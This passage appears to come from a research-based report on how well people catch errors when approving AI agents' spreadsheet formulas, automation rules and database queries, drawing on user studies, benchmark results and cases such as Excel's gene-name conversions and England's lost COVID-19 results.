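Suppose the manager who wanted the invoice column also asks for a rule: "If an invoice is unpaid and more than 30 days old, put the customer's account on hold." The agent builds it and presents that sentence for approval.

Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, distinguish two kinds of trigger. An event happens at one point in time, as when a doorbell rings or an invoice turns 31 days old. A state is a condition that is true or false at any given time, such as whether it is raining or whether an invoice is more than 30 days old. The manager's sentence describes a state, but software has to act at a particular moment. It could act once, when an unpaid invoice passes the 30-day mark, or it could check every morning and act whenever the condition is true.

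Suppose the rule starts on 1 December. Customer A owes 2,000 on an invoice dated 1 October, and customer B owes 1,000 on one dated 5 November. A clerk lifts B's hold on 8 December after a phone call, and B pays two days later.

| Date | Rule acts once, as an invoice passes 30 days | Rule checks every morning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December: rule starts | Nothing happens | A goes on hold |
| 6 December: B's invoice passes 30 days | B goes on hold | B goes on hold |
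| 8 December: clerk lifts B's hold | B stays off hold | B is back on hold the next morning |
| 10 December: B pays | B stays off hold | B stays on hold |

The first version never acts on customer A, who owes more and has owed it for longer, because A's invoice passed the threshold a month before the rule existed. The second version overrides the clerk's decision and keeps B on hold after B has paid.

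That last problem comes from the action, not the trigger. Sending an email is instantaneous, and brewing coffee ends by itself after a few minutes. Huang and Cakmak call an action "sustained" if the change it makes lasts, like turning on a light or putting an account on hold. Reversing that change takes a second rule, and the manager's sentence doesn't include one.

### How people read and write these rules

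Huang and Cakmak first surveyed 60 people online, about half of whom had no programming experience, and asked when various smart-home rules would act. When the trigger was a single event, 76% of the answers had the action start as soon as the event occurred. When the trigger was a single state, only 37% had it start as soon as the state became true. No answer won a majority for a rule that required two states, that it was raining and that it was between 3 and 4 pm. 38% thought the action could start at any time while both were true, and 30% thought it would start as soon as both were.

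People also disagreed about whether a light would stay on after a rule had turned it on. About 56% of answers said it would when the trigger was an event, compared with 33% when it was a state. (The paper's text describes the 33% as people who expected the light to go off, but its chart shows the opposite.) An approver who thought a rule's effect was temporary would expect the hold in the invoice rule to end when the customer paid.

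In a second study, 42 people built rules themselves, in an interface modelled on IFTTT.

| What the rules should do | Got it right | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Email you if there is motion at home during working hours | 71% | Leaving out the hours |
| Email you on days when you reach work by 9:00 | 29% | Combining two events |
| Heat the house when it is below 40°F outside, otherwise keep the thermostat off | 14% | Never turning it off |

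The mistake in the second row produces a rule that looks sensible. It sends the email when you get to work and the clock reaches nine. Half of the participants wrote this rule. Both parts are events, so the rule works only if you arrive at exactly nine, and someone who arrives at 8:50 gets no email.

The other two mistakes are omissions, like the missing condition in the invoice formula. The thermostat result is more worrying because the instructions explicitly required the thermostat to be off as much as possible. Participants still wrote only half of the rules needed, probably because they expected the heating to turn itself off.

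The same people still misread rules after writing some themselves. They were asked what would happen if they arrived home at 5 pm under a rule that turns on the lights if you arrive home and it is between 6 and 11 pm. Nothing would happen, because the arrival is over before the period begins, but only 57% gave that answer. In the earlier survey, 85% of answers to questions about one event and one state were right, though those questions offered fewer ways to be wrong.

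Some of these wrong answers are more reasonable than they sound, because Huang and Cakmak marked them against their own assumptions about how a rule system behaves, and another product could sensibly behave differently. Most of their participants had never heard of IFTTT, so an office worker who uses rules every day may do better. But an approver who knows one product well could still misread a rule in another, since the same wording can work differently in each.

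Wording helps somewhat. Zancanaro et al. (2022) found some evidence that reading an explicit account of how the system evaluates and activates rules helped people identify rules that did not do what was wanted. Their observations also suggest that using "when" for events and "while" for states helps people tell the two apart. An approver who read "When an invoice passes 30 days, while it is unpaid" would at least know that customer A is safe.

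### Spotting a faulty rule somebody else wrote

Approvers read rules more than they write them. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), by Brackenbury and colleagues, asked 153 people to predict what prewritten rules would do. Half of the rules contained faults, which the researchers had sorted into ten classes involving control flow, timing and mistaken expectations. For most classes, people found a rule's behaviour harder to predict when it contained a fault.

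People predict the behaviour of faulty rules badly, which is a problem for approval because a reader who misunderstands a rule has only their own prediction to go on. If they imagine the rule doing what they wanted, they have no reason to object. A reader who misunderstands a faulty formula may still notice a strange value in the cell.

A later survey tested whether 447 people could spot undesirable patterns in sets of rules, such as two rules with the same trigger, one of which locks a door while the other unlocks it. Success varied considerably. Participants also wrote general policies for what the devices should do. In some scenarios more than 90% wrote an appropriate policy, and in others nobody did. People's ability to judge automations depends so heavily on the rule that a single average would be a poor summary of it.

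People in that survey did not always agree that the patterns checking tools flag are undesirable. Two rules that a tool flags as contradictory may be deliberate, for instance if an office puts late payers on hold but exempts one large customer. The approver may know this from information the tool lacks, so people will be right to dismiss some warnings.

Agents that write automations can check their own work, but the checks may miss the same omissions. *FARM* (2026) describes a system in which language models choose a trigger and an action and connect the data between them. Another language model, the verifier, scores the result from 0 to 1, and the system tries another combination if the score is below 0.5. The verifier checks whether the connections make sense, every field the action requires has a value, and the automation can run without errors. An automation that emails a payment reminder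 to every customer with an old invoice could meet all three standards and still send reminders to customers who had paid.

### Choosing between two versions

An approver who asks for a correction to a set of rules has to decide whether the new version is better than the first. *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people do this.

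Their running example is a front door that should stay locked whenever Alice is asleep or it is night. One set of rules relocks the door only if it is unlocked while Alice is asleep *and* it is night, so the door stays unlocked if someone unlocks it while she is napping in the afternoon or awake at night. A second set fixes this by splitting the rule in two, one for when Alice is asleep and one for night-time. A third set is worded differently from the second but behaves identically. A display that highlights changed text would mark differences between all three, and the reader would have to work out that only the first set behaves differently.

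Zhao and colleagues recruited 107 people online, just over half of whom had some technical background. Each person compared versions of a set of rules using one of five displays. Two conventional displays showed the text of the rules, one of them with the changes highlighted. The other three showed what the changes would do. One drew the situations in which the versions would act differently, one asked users which outcome they wanted in each situation, and one listed things that would always or never be true, such as "the front door will always be locked".

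On average, people got 2.9 of the six tasks right, which is not much better than guessing. Random choices would get nearly two right, because two tasks had yes-or-no answers and three others asked which of two versions, if any, met a goal. But the researchers deliberately made several tasks difficult to bring out differences between the displays, so a typical office rule should be easier. People did well with the rules alone when the rules were short.

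With long rule sets, where several rules affected the same device, the displays of outcomes were often significantly better than the conventional displays. People who used them did not take significantly longer. However, no display was best at everything, and in a task with 27 versions to choose from, none of the new displays was clearly better than the conventional ones.

After each task, people rated how sure they were of their answer. These ratings did not differ significantly between displays, even where accuracy did. This fits Panko's finding that students were hardly any surer of spreadsheets they had built in groups, although those were correct much more often. Because the ratings used a seven-point agreement scale, they can't show whether people were overconfident, only that confidence was a poor guide to which display had helped them answer accurately.

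For some versions, the display of "always" and "never" statements reported that no such statement applied. A few people took this to mean that the programs were the same. A summary of an agent's changes could mislead in a similar way if it has no category for the change that matters. For example, "No formulas changed" would be true even if the agent had turned off a mail rule.

### Waiting for the rule to misbehave

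If approvers can't reliably predict what a rule will do, they could approve it provisionally and watch it run. *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studied how well this works. It put 30 people in charge of a simulated house with 162 devices, using rules that were nearly right but occasionally did the wrong thing. One set, meant to keep a room bright, sometimes opened the shades while people were asleep. Participants had to notice the problem, find its cause and change the rules. They spent 84 hours on this in total, and without extra tools they often couldn't fix the rules.

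Zhang and colleagues built a simulator partly because faults in real rules take so long to appear. A home automation rule may act only a couple of times a day, so days or weeks can pass before anything goes wrong. The same would be true of many office rules. If a rule acts three times a week and gets one case in 20 wrong, and the cases are independent, there is a 54% chance (0.95^12) that it will make no mistakes in its first four weeks. By then, the person who approved it has probably stopped watching.

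Watching an automation works better for catching unwanted actions, such as opening the shades at night, than for catching missing ones, unless somebody keeps a separate list of what should have happened. If the invoice rule puts B on hold by mistake, B will probably call, but A is unlikely to complain if the rule never puts it on hold.

At least one system has been field-tested in real offices. *Trace2TAP*, which proposes rules after analysing logs of how people operate their devices, ran in seven offices after trial runs in ten others. The workers frequently chose rules that the system ranked highly, but they sometimes chose rules that looked worse on standard measures of accuracy, because they had different priorities for what to automate. They may have used judgement the system lacked, or they may have followed the ranking until a rule happened to appeal to them. Either way, choosing a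 rule is different from finding a fault in one, and a rule that turns on an unwanted office light does less harm than one that puts an unwanted hold on a customer's account.

### Queries and the rows that never appear

A query can go wrong in a way that checking its results will not reveal. Suppose a company keeps 400 invoices in a database, of which 300 are paid, 88 are unpaid and 12 have no status because nobody entered one. All 12 are in fact unpaid. The manager asks for every invoice that customers still owe, and the agent proposes:

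`SELECT customer, amount FROM invoices WHERE status <> 'Paid'`

The symbol `<>` means "is not equal to", so the query appears to select every invoice whose status is not "Paid". Most readers would expect 100 rows, but the query returns 88. SQL, the standard language for such queries, treats a missing value as unknown and returns only rows for which the condition is definitely true. It leaves out invoices with no status because an unknown status might be "Paid".

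An approver could check all 88 rows against the customers' files and find every one correct, because the error is that 12 rows are missing. Spot checks of the invoice column had some chance of finding an error, since 20 of the 400 amounts were wrong, but no check of the listed rows can find this one. Reading the query helps little unless the reader knows how SQL treats missing values. A plain-English explanation from the agent, "this lists all invoices that are not marked as paid", would make things worse, because it implies that the list includes the 12 missing invoices, which are not marked as paid either.

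The approver can detect the fault by checking how many invoices remain. The database holds 400 invoices and 300 are paid, so 100 should remain. But the result includes neither the total nor the number paid, so the approver has to know both already or think to ask for them.

Merges lose rows in a similar way. If the agent matches the unpaid invoices to a customer list by name and keeps only the matches, an invoice for "Smith & Co" will be dropped if the list has "Smith and Company". The remaining rows will all have correct names, amounts and email addresses.

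People who write such analyses increasingly work with an AI system and also let it propose checks. *IntentLint* (2026) describes a tool that monitors the requests people type during an AI-assisted data analysis and warns them when a request conflicts with a rule they have adopted. It also suggests new rules, which users can accept, edit or reject. In a trial, some participants accepted nearly all the suggested rules, thinking of them as "safety nets" that might catch a problem later without needing attention now.

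*IntentLint* takes this as a sign that its design is unintrusive, which may be right. But the result could look the same if people were approving rules without reading them closely, because any trouble a rule causes comes later. Some of the rules about variable names were too strict and warned of conflicts between two pieces of an analysis that never interacted. An approver who had accepted every suggestion would have to recognise those warnings as false alarms, possibly without remembering that they had agreed to the rule behind them.

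### Two errors that looked normal

Thousands of published scientific articles contain gene names that Excel had turned into dates. The share of affected articles did not fall between the first large scan in 2016 and the recount by Abeysooriya and colleagues in 2021. The people who let these errors through included authors, reviewers and editors who knew what a gene name looks like, and surely all of them would have said no if asked whether "1-Mar" is a gene.

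Excel can convert gene names that resemble dates into dates. Only a small number of names do, so a list of several thousand genes may contain a handful of converted names scattered among correct ones. The conversion doesn't change the number of rows or the measurements next to each name, and Excel gives no error message because a date is a valid value. The list is usually published as a supplementary file to an article, and a reader who looks up a few genes will most likely find them intact.

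The next step can also hide the damage. If a researcher merges the list with another by gene name, "1-Mar" will have no match and may be dropped, leaving only real genes in the merged file. The error is easiest to see before the merge, by sorting the column from A to Z. Excel stores dates as numbers and sorts numbers before text, so the converted names move to the top.

Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, England's daily COVID-19 figures missed 15,841 positive cases, and contact tracers heard about those people late. Laboratories sent their results to Public Health England as text files, and an automatic process loaded these into Excel templates for other systems to use. The templates used the old XLS format, which holds 65,536 rows, and each result took up several rows. Once a template was full, the process left off the remaining results.

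Public Health England's staff could not tell from a full template that results were missing, because every row they could see was a real result and nothing marked where the rest should have continued. On average nearly 2,000 cases a day were missing, but the daily totals still ran to several thousand. Case numbers were changing quickly, and nobody could say from memory what the right total was. People who had tested positive still got their own results, so they had no reason to complain.

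The two cases called for different checks. The wrong values in the gene lists were visible, and an expert who looked at the right row would have recognised them. In the COVID-19 files, results were missing, and medical knowledge would not have helped anyone who had only the output. The useful check was to compare the number of results the laboratories sent with the number that arrived. Knowing the business well therefore gives an approver some protection against a data operation that alters values, but much less against one that drops them.

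### One approval, many consequences

Someone who approves the invoice column and spots a mistake the next day can correct the formula, and all 400 amounts will change. The rule about accounts may have put 30 customers on hold before anyone notices a mistake in it, and correcting the rule will not release them unless somebody writes the new version to do so. If the rule sent an email, nobody can reverse that. An approver can at least judge whether a rule's effects are reversible without understanding its logic, and irreversibility is a sensible reason to read a proposal more slowly.

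Bulk changes to data raise the same problem for many rows at once. If an agent offers to remove 214 duplicate customers from a list of 5,000, the approver will probably look at the remaining list, which will be tidy. Any customer removed by mistake will be among the 214. For example, the agent may treat two different people called J. Patel as one. The approver would learn far more from checking 20 of the removed rows than 20 of the others, but the agent has to show them. If it has already deleted them, the approver has to suspect a mistake and then find the rows in an earlier copy of the file.

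## What happens when office workers review a spreadsheet agent's work?

How much an approver has to catch depends first on how often the agent is wrong, and estimates of that vary widely. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, put the success rate of spreadsheet agents at 44% to 70%. By autumn 2026 that range was too low for short, self-contained requests, on which the best agents scored above 90%, and probably too high for large business workbooks, at least if success means getting every cell right.

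### How often agents get spreadsheet tasks right

The 44% to 70% range comes from *SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, a test made up of 912 real questions from Excel forums. It tries each solution on several versions of the spreadsheet, so a formula that happens to work on one set of data can still fail. In October 2025 the software company Shortcut (2025) listed its own agent first with 59.25% and Microsoft's Copilot second with 57.2%. By June 2026 the top score was 73.46%, according to GMT8 Press' *WPS AI Excel Agent tops the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard, surpassing Microsoft and OpenAI* (2026). According to the same source, this was the first agent to beat the human experts, which would mean that the experts also got more than a quarter of the questions wrong by the test's standard.

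Agents score much higher on a "verified" set of 400 of these tasks. *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) reports that the software company GRID's agent scored 91.25% in July. Some of the increase from 73% is probably due to the choice of tasks rather than better agents.

Another vendor's post, GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*, reports a slightly higher score, which put its agent second on the public leaderboard, and describes the remaining failures. The company disputed 21 of the test's verdicts, nine of them over how to read the question, and the organisers agreed with four. It accepted 11 failures as real, including one where the formula lacked a $ sign, which keeps a cell reference fixed when someone copies the formula. When the company ran those 11 tasks ten times each, its agent succeeded at least half the time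 on seven. The company treats this as reassuring, and it is reassuring about what the agent can do, but it also means that an approver may see the same request produce a correct formula one month and a faulty one the next.

| Test | Task | What counts as success | Top score, unless noted | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench, 912 tasks | A question from an Excel forum | Right answer on the test spreadsheets | 73.46% | June 2026 |
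| SpreadsheetBench, 400 verified tasks | The same kind of question | Right answer | 91.25% (GRID's agent, not the top score) | July 2026 |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Building, repairing or charting a business workbook | Every cell right, except for charts | 34.89% | March 2026 |
| Excel Modeling Benchmark | Building a financial model | Partial credit | 76.67% | October 2026 |
| GDP.xlsx | Reasoning about a professional workbook | Not stated | 38.3% | Autumn 2026 |

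The third row comes from *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), which has 321 tasks. The average task has 12 sheets and nearly 600 cells to change. An agent passes a building or repair task only if every cell matches the experts' answer, including the cells it should have left alone. The best model in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, passed about 112 of the 321 tasks, although on average it got the right answer in 77% of the cells it had to change. Claude for Excel scored 15.4% on a sample of 30 difficult tasks, the highest of the four commercial spreadsheet products tested.

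Agents have improved since then. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed 24% of the tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, scored 53% on the Excel Modeling Benchmark, and its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 75%. On GDP.xlsx, the same two models scored 10% and 38%, according to the leaderboard page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. The newest agents would therefore probably score higher than the 35% from March, but these figures don't suggest that they now get most large workbooks entirely right.

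All these tests may also overstate how well agents would do in an office. The instructions in *SpreadsheetBench 2* average 429 words, and two experts independently solved every task to make sure it had only one correct answer. The manager's request for the invoice column was about a dozen words long and didn't define "owed". A test that excludes ambiguous requests will produce few errors like the missing condition for paid invoices. On the other hand, *SpreadsheetBench 2* counts a single harmless difference from the experts' workbook as a failure, and an office might not mind it.

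### Mostly right workbooks, and correct formulas with wrong values

On the financial modelling tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 got 90% of the target cells right but only 34% of the workbooks entirely right. If each cell had independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, almost no workbook would have been free of errors, because these tasks required more than 1,100 changed cells on average. The errors must therefore cluster in the other two-thirds of the workbooks, which had an average of about 84% of their target cells right.

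If all of those failed workbooks had the average error rate, an approver who checked five random target cells in one of them would have a 57% chance of seeing a wrong value (1 − 0.84^5, using the unrounded rate). The actual chance is lower because some of the workbooks had far fewer errors than average.

The 10% of wrong cells and the 3.9% that Panko reports for people in experiments measure different things. *SpreadsheetBench 2* compares values, so one mistake near the start of a chain of calculations makes every later cell in the chain wrong. Researchers who count people's errors usually count only the original mistake.

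Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on financial models that would take an expert at least five hours to build. When agents build a model from scratch, graders check its formulas and numbers separately. A formula passes if it refers to the right inputs. Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest overall score in October 2026, passed 89% of the formula checks and 64% of the numerical ones. Vals AI attributes the gap to correct formulas that draw on a cell whose value is wrong.

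That gap matters for anyone who approves formulas by reading them one at a time. The total of the invoice column is a small example, because its SUM formula is correct but some of the amounts it adds are wrong. In a model with dozens of linked steps, an approver could read the formula behind the final valuation, find no mistake in it, and accept a wrong number. To catch the error, they would have to trace the inputs back through the workbook, which is roughly what a participant in Srinivasa Ragavan and colleagues' study called a rabbit hole.

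An agent's explanation can also be right when its formulas are wrong. In one failed task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to fill gaps in a bank's financial model. It calculated book value per share as total equity divided by shares outstanding, the textbook definition, but its formulas referred to rows that held other items in that workbook. Only 4% of the target cells were correct. An approver with an accounting background would probably accept the definition and so might be less likely to check the row numbers.

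An approver in March also could not have safely handed the checking back to an agent. For the debugging tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, experts put errors into finished workbooks without telling the agent where they were. Claude Opus 4.6 fully repaired 12 of 100 workbooks and got half of the affected cells right. The hardest errors to repair were those that Excel marks with a code such as #REF!, which a person would easily notice.

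### Pausing at every step

An approver who receives a finished workbook has to work out what the agent did. Sabouri and colleagues wanted to know whether it helps to follow the agent's work as it happens. They first watched eight people use a simple prototype that paused between steps and highlighted the cells it changed. Four said the highlighting didn't show how the agent had calculated the new values. Five hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't tell how the correction would affect later ones. Copilot and Claude for Excel highlight changed cells in much the same way, so their users may well have the same complaint about the highlighting.

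The researchers then built an agent called Pista. Before starting, it lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values. It stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each stop, the user sees an explanation and can look at the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. The user can also ask a question, correct that step alone, or try a different approach while keeping the original.

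Sixteen people used the agent Pista for one task and a stripped-down version for another, in varying order. The stripped-down version made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Twelve participants were graduate students and four worked in financial analytics, and most had one to five years' experience with spreadsheets. The tasks took up to 15 minutes each and involved looking up prices or probabilities on another sheet, summarising the results and cleaning or colouring data. A financial analyst had checked each task's five requirements for clarity.

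| | Pista | Finished work only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues noticed per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Coded points in participants' explanations | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |

The difference in requirements met is about two out of 80. Assuming the two sets of sessions are independent, the results are compatible with Pista being about 20 percentage points better or worse, so the study can't rule out an effect large enough to matter in either direction. Issues noticed totaled about 34 against 28 across all sessions. Sabouri and colleagues don't report a significance test for either result.

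The issue count also includes issues that the tool itself detected. An issue was any mismatch between what the participant wanted and what the agent did, so a wrong colour could count as much as a wrong price.

The third row is the strongest evidence for Pista. After each task, participants explained what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted the steps, reasons, formulas, specific cells and errors they mentioned. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015). However, Pista's users had just clicked through written explanations, and people can repeat an explanation without being able to tell whether it is correct. Participants who had seen only the finished work talked mainly about where the agent had gone wrong, which is at least as relevant to approval as describing the steps.

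Participants also wrote much shorter prompts with Pista, because they could correct one step without restating the whole task. They probably also wrote fewer prompts, although the paper gives two different averages for Pista, 3.18 and 2.19, compared with 4.00 for the other agent. The lower average may exclude corrections to single steps.

### Who looked at the formulas?

Only six of the 16 participants used the view that showed the formula with the cells it read and filled. Ten used the explanations, and 15 switched between alternative versions. The ten who didn't use the formula view could still have seen a formula by clicking on a cell. But an office worker with a deadline seems unlikely to look at formulas more often than these participants, since their tasks were about formulas, most of them said they normally double-check an AI's calculations by hand, and the researchers were recording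 the session.

In 2023, Gu and colleagues studied how data analysts verify AI-generated analyses, and distinguished checking the procedure from checking the data. For the invoice column, checking the procedure means reading the IF formula, and checking the data means looking at what customers appear to owe. Checking the data is more likely to expose the paid invoices. Sabouri and colleagues cite the study for the mental effort that either kind of checking takes.

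ColDeco, a tool that Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues presented in 2023, splits a generated formula into intermediate columns. For a formula that adds a 5% fee to invoices more than 30 days old, one column might show whether the invoice is old enough and another the amount with the fee. Anybody could then see that the invoice in row 4 is old enough and that adding 5% to its 800 gives 840.

The extra columns would make the logic error from the first version of the example, a fee for every 30 days, much easier to spot, because one of them would show the number of fees. They would do little to reveal the missing condition, because they show only what the formula calculates, and the formula doesn't check whether the customer has paid.

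### Does taking part beat reviewing afterwards?

Sabouri and colleagues argue that meaningful oversight requires "active participation" rather than better ways of reviewing the work afterwards. They also argue that participants in their study caught errors they would have missed in a later review.

The experiment can't support the first half of that claim, because it didn't test an improved form of later review. It compared Pista only with a finished sheet and a summary. Pista added pauses, explanations, visible formulas, suggested questions, single-step corrections and alternative versions, all at once. Most of these could also accompany a finished workbook. If the extra understanding came from the explanations, an agent could attach them afterwards and spare the user the pauses.

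The evidence for the second half is what participants said. Five said the list of decisions at the start helped them notice problems they would have missed, and another said the walkthrough drew their attention to a formatting choice they wouldn't have thought to check. There is no reason to doubt these reports, and they are the most relevant to omissions, since a line about paid invoices in that list would have exposed the fault in column F. But the help came from the agent's suggestions at least as much as from the user's presence at each step.

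About half of the requirements remained unmet in both conditions, which suggests that taking part did not lead people to catch many more of the errors that mattered. Time was short, so some of the unmet requirements may reflect unfinished work rather than mistakes that participants accepted, and a larger study might find an improvement that this one was too small to detect. The evidence so far is that people who took part understood the agent's work better and found it easier to correct.

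Participants also trusted Pista more, which could be good or bad. One said that, because of this trust, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" with Pista. Another checked its work by hand and still trusted it more. Sabouri and colleagues present the growth in trust as a step towards calibration, meaning trust that matches the agent's reliability. But Pista's sheets were hardly more likely to meet the requirements than the other agent's. When accuracy stays about the same, more trust improves calibration only if people were too suspicious to begin with. Half of the requirements were unmet, so suspicion seems to have been reasonable.

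### Answering questions and approving plans

Some agents ask for approval before they change anything. Kumar and colleagues tested this approach at Microsoft in February 2026 with 24 people who used spreadsheets regularly and knew how formulas worked. Almost none had used a spreadsheet agent before. Each participant did one task with an agent that asked questions and presented a plan, and a similar task with an agent that started work immediately. Half created a household budget and a personal schedule, and the others chose a holiday and a film from large tables of data.

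People replied directly to 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and these replies contained 44% of everything they told the agent they wanted. Without the planning stage, people asked for a similar number of different things, but they made 41% of their requests only after the agent had edited the workbook, compared with 14% when it planned first.

They responded much less to the plans. Ten of the 24 changed the first plan at all, and only two edited it directly on the screen. They made an average of 0.7 requests per session in response to the plan, compared with 4.1 in reply to questions. Perhaps people had already said all they wanted by the time the plan appeared, and a good plan needs no changes. But people can also approve a plan without adding any information, which they can't do when answering a question.

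This difference matters for the questions people skip. Kumar and colleagues told their agent to make an assumption when a question went unanswered and state it in the plan, rather than ask again. So if the office worker ignored a question about paid invoices, the agent's guess would appear among the steps of the plan, and most participants left the plan unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues raise the possibility of automation bias, the tendency to go along with what a machine suggests. Their participants mostly followed the topics the agent asked about and then the plan it proposed. The finished workbooks contained similar information with and without planning, although the budgets made without planning spread it over more tables. When participants had to choose between "very satisfied" and "very unsatisfied" with the result, 22 of 24 chose "very satisfied" after planning, and 23 did without it.

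These findings don't show whether people caught mistakes. Choosing a film and planning a personal schedule have no correct answer, and the researchers compared the workbooks' contents, not whether the formulas were right. The study does give some context for an approver's habits, because participants had a real say in the result and still rarely used their chance to change the plan. In an office, the plan will often concern a report for somebody else, and the approver may care less about its details, or more if a mistake would embarrass them.

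*Plan-Then-Execute*, a 2025 paper by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, studied people using agents as everyday assistants. According to Sabouri and colleagues' summary, it found that flawed plans can easily mislead users when they sound plausible. Everyday assistance differs from checking a workbook, but a spreadsheet plan gives the reader no more information to judge it by, since it contains neither formulas nor results.

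The people in Kumar and colleagues' study nevertheless liked having a plan. Fourteen of them praised being able to edit or rearrange its steps, though only two did so. Kumar and colleagues see value in such control even when nobody uses it. They cite a 2024 study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, in which tools for steering an AI's data analysis made people feel more in control without improving their performance. That is a fair argument about users' comfort, but an organisation that relies on the plan stage to stop errors has more reason to worry, because an approver who feels in control may see less need to check the result.

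Involving people sometimes improves results. Sabouri and colleagues cite SQLucid, a 2024 tool by Tian and colleagues that explains a database query in plain language and lets the user correct the query by editing the explanation. Non-experts completed tasks more accurately with it, possibly because the explanation describes the query the system has already written, whereas a plan describes only what an agent intends to write.

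### What it would take to measure detection

In the older experiments, researchers knew how many errors a spreadsheet contained, so they could calculate that checkers found about 60% of them. Neither Sabouri and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues planted errors in the agent's work, so their studies have no detection rate. The 2.12 issues per session could be most of what was wrong or a small part of it.

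A study that planted errors would need to be larger than either of these. Researchers would need about 150 planted errors for each way of presenting the agent's work to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 75% at the conventional 5% significance level. With 16 participants, that means nine or ten errors per person for each presentation, and more if some people are much better checkers than others. The study would also need to include correct proposals, because otherwise an approver who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

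The materials for a study of how office workers review an agent's work largely exist, since the debugging tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* are workbooks with planted errors and known answers. The workbooks average 21 sheets, though, so most would be too big for a short session. Letting an agent make its own mistakes on small requests would be more realistic, but if the agent got 91% of them right, each participant would have to review more than 110 proposals, on average, to see ten wrong ones.

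## How does approving an agent's proposal differ from checking a colleague's spreadsheet?

Panko's average detection rate of 60% comes from people checking spreadsheets that other people had built. Approvers also check work they did not build, but theirs was made by an AI agent. That changes which errors occur and how often, though not every change makes the approver's job harder.

### Nobody to ask

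A colleague has usually corrected a spreadsheet once before anyone else sees it. In a 1984 study by Allwood, which Panko describes, students solving statistics problems sometimes sensed that something was wrong and looked for the error. They also checked recent steps for no particular reason, and these routine checks caught many errors they had not suspected. Someone approving an agent's proposal takes no part in this earlier correction.

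Agents can check their own work, but some of their checks can't fail. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *MBABench-2.0*, had 20 agents build 101 financial workbooks from scratch. In one workbook, the agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average.

On the other hand, builders can miss errors in their own work. Someone who has misunderstood a rule will probably check the formula against the same misunderstanding, and many of the errors that Allwood's students missed had never made them suspicious. A fresh reader has a better chance of noticing such errors. The detection experiments mostly gave people somebody else's work, so they don't show how much better a fresh reader does than the builder.

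The clearer loss when approving an agent's proposal is that no person can explain what each formula is for. When Powell and colleagues asked spreadsheets' builders about suspicious items, most turned out not to be errors. An agent will answer such questions immediately, but its explanation can be right even when its formula is wrong, so its answer is much weaker evidence that the formula is correct.

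### Fewer slips, more misreadings

Poeltl and colleagues sorted every workbook with a wrong answer by the main cause of the error. In the table, the stronger group is 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models, and the weaker group is eight agents built on other models.

| Main cause of the wrong answer | All agents | Stronger agents | Weaker agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the instructions or lacked professional judgement | 72% | 85% | 52% |
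| Built or delivered the workbook wrongly | 26% | 13% | 47% |
| Let an implausible result pass | 2% | 2% | 1% |

One agent took "bi-weekly" pay to mean a full month's salary paid twice a month. In another task, seven agents reported the balance of a company's share capital, 933.6 million, when the question asked for the related cash flow, 26.4 million. Since so many agents made the same mistake, a second agent's agreement with the first one's reading should not reassure an approver much.

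The percentages are shares of the failures, not error rates. The stronger agents failed on fewer tasks, so misreadings can make up a larger share of their failures without being more frequent.

Other tests suggest that agents still make many errors that look like slips. *SpreadsheetBench 2*, which mostly gives agents large existing workbooks, attributes most failures to inspecting the workbook too little and choosing the wrong cells to change. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) analyses the mistakes of a model trained to write single formulas. In complex formulas, 28% of the errors were a wrong return column, 17% were a wrong filter value, and only 4% were a missing or unnecessary condition. The missing condition in the invoice formula would belong to that last group, but missing conditions may be more common in offices, where requests tend to leave more unsaid.

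The best guess is that most errors are misreadings when a strong agent builds something new, and that wrong references remain common when it has to navigate somebody else's workbook. A shift towards misreadings makes checking harder, even if the checker is as good as before. For example, a checker who finds 90% of slips and 30% of misreadings would find 60% of all errors if the two were equally common, but only 39% if 85% were misreadings.

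Agents also make an error that approvers can easily see by selecting the cell. *MBABench* (2026), an earlier version of the same test, reports that agents working inside Excel often typed fixed values where a formula belonged. A fixed value may be right today, but it won't update when the data change.

### What the approver knows about the business

Misreadings are also the errors that someone who knows the business is most likely to catch. In one of Poeltl and colleagues' tasks, an agent compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. A finance manager who had drawn up that budget might notice at once, while a student would have little reason to object. Another agent let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made the estimated market about 50 times too large.

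If business knowledge raised the detection rate for misreadings from 30% to 60%, the checker in the example above would find about 65% of all errors instead of 39%. That would more than make up for the harder mix of errors. The 60% is an assumption, but Galletta's finding that accountants caught more accounting errors suggests that business knowledge helps.

The person who made the request is best placed to catch a misreading. In the invoice example, that is the manager. The office worker who approves the formula may know the customers but not what the manager meant by "owed". Approvers also have to connect what they know with what is on the screen, which most of Bishop and McDaid's professionals failed to do with the 70,000 limit.

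### When errors become rare

As agents improve, approvers will see fewer errors, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Psychologists have studied this mainly in visual search, where someone looks for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

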